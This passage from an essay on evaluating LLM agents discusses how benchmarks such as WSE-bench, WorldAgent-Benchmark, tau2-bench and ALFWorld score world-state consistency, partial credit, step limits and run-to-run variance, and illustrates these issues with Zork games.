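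A step counts as a contradiction only if it meets three conditions:

- The starting world or an earlier step clearly established a fact.
- The new step clearly establishes something incompatible about the same thing at the same time.
- Nothing in the new step explains the change.

If the keys go into the coat pocket and Ana later takes them from the bowl, that is a contradiction unless the text explains how they got back there. Gaps in the story and a player's failed attempts don't count as contradictions.

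Chen and colleagues listed WorldAgent-Benchmark's required events in advance, so a model loses points if it fails to record that the guard took the gate card. In WSE-bench, a model that never mentions the handover may not contradict anything. WSE-bench therefore measures only whether a model is consistent with itself, which may be the best available standard for a story whose events aren't fixed in advance.

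A story can also avoid contradictions by developing little or stopping early, so WSE-bench scores development and length separately. The 12 models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models mainly kept the story going longer and did not reliably contradict it less.

The majority vote of three model judges matched human labels with 85.7% accuracy in a sample of 120 stories. Judging errors matter more than usual because the consistency score depends on the first contradiction. If the judges wrongly flagged 2% of consistent steps, with errors independent from step to step, about a third of flawless 20-step stories would appear to contain a contradiction.

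### Right answers by luck, and other right answers

Many chores have more than one acceptable result. If the task is to put a mug on any of three shelves, comparing the whole house with one stored final state would reject two of the three correct solutions. It is better to check a condition, such as whether the mug is on a shelf. Overly narrow references might explain some of the nine correct tau2-bench episodes that failed the final-state comparison.

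An agent can also reach the right state in the wrong way. Im cites a study of tau2-bench's airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, who found that 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the database violated the policy even when the final state was correct. In a house, an agent that has forgotten where it left a mug may happen to open the right cupboard first. WorldAgent-Benchmark partly addresses this by also requiring the log to contain an event that produced the result. Asking the agent where the mug is before it starts looking would also help.

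### Early errors, partial credit and step limits

One mistake can make later answers wrong if they depend on it. Suppose a test has 20 items, each building on the one before, and the agent's only error of its own is on the fifth. If the agent continues from its own wrong state, it may get only four items right. If the test restores the correct state after each item, the agent gets 19 right. The lower score measures how the agent would do without help, and the higher one measures how well it handles each change.

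WorldAgent-Benchmark scores each round on the record up to that point, so later corrections don't change the score of a failed round. This makes sense for a shared world, where a player may already have acted on the error. WSE-bench's consistency score stops at the first contradiction, so a story with one early contradiction can score the same as one that contradicts itself at every later step.

Partial credit makes a score more informative but can reward inactivity. If a checklist requires a closed fridge and the fridge starts closed, an agent that does nothing earns that point. WorldAgent-Benchmark counts prohibitions the model respects toward completion, and a model that records no events would presumably respect most of them. Reporting an idle agent's score would show how many points require no action.

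A step limit makes scores depend on speed as well as tracking. WSE-bench treats a story that stops early without a contradiction as unfinished instead of failed. If two of ten stories stop after step 4, and two of the remaining eight contradict themselves at step 5, WSE-bench would estimate that 75% of stories are still consistent. Counting the unfinished stories as consistent would give 80%, and counting them as contradictory would give 60%.

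The 75% estimate assumes that the unfinished stories would have gone much like the finished ones. That is reasonable if a connection failed, but less reasonable if a household agent ran out of steps because it kept searching the same drawer, since the problem being measured ended the episode.

### Running the same agent again

A single run can also mislead because the same agent may act differently the next time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, using three models. Single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. They varied even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to minimize randomness in a model's output. An improvement of two or three points may therefore be due to chance.

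Scores on smaller tests can vary more between runs. On the 134 ALFWorld chores, the standard deviation could be up to 4.3 points for an agent that succeeds about half the time. Chance could therefore explain the gap of about four points between Gemini 3 Flash's scores with and without more reasoning.

A model's average score can also be stable while its results on individual tasks vary from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on a set of coding tasks, and its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100. But of 32 test cases, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 only in some runs. On one long office task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), small early differences led a Qwen model to earn 80% of the points in one run and 10% in another.

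Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and reporting both the chance that at least one run succeeds and the chance that all of them do. The second matters more to someone who relies on the agent every day. For example, an agent that finds a set of keys in 60% of independent runs will find them at least once in three attempts 94% of the time, but in all three only 22% of the time.

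*Same Agent, Different Score*, a blog post about some fifty games of Zork, illustrates several of these problems. In five games of up to 100 turns each, Gemma 4 26B scored 25, 25, 0, 40 and 5. It took risks and often died, but its best game took only 48 turns. Mistral Small 24B played more cautiously and usually survived longer, so a shorter limit would probably have lowered its scores more.

The program running the games also went through three versions. The table shows the average scores with each.

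| Version | Gemma 4 26B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 13.0 | 19.5 |
| Second | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Third | 19.0 | 12.0 |

The first version let the models wander in circles and sometimes inserted a made-up action when a connection timed out. The second ended a game if the model seemed stuck in one place, which stopped two of Gemma's games in the kitchen while the model was collecting a bottle, some garlic and other useful items. The third let a model stay in a room as long as most of its recent actions were different.

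Nearly all of these averages come from only five games, so chance could explain much of the change, including the switch in which model was ahead. But the two games that ended in the kitchen were definitely scoring errors. They were found because the program had logged every turn, including the model's action, location and reasoning. Judging by the averages alone, the second version had simply seemed more accurate than the first.
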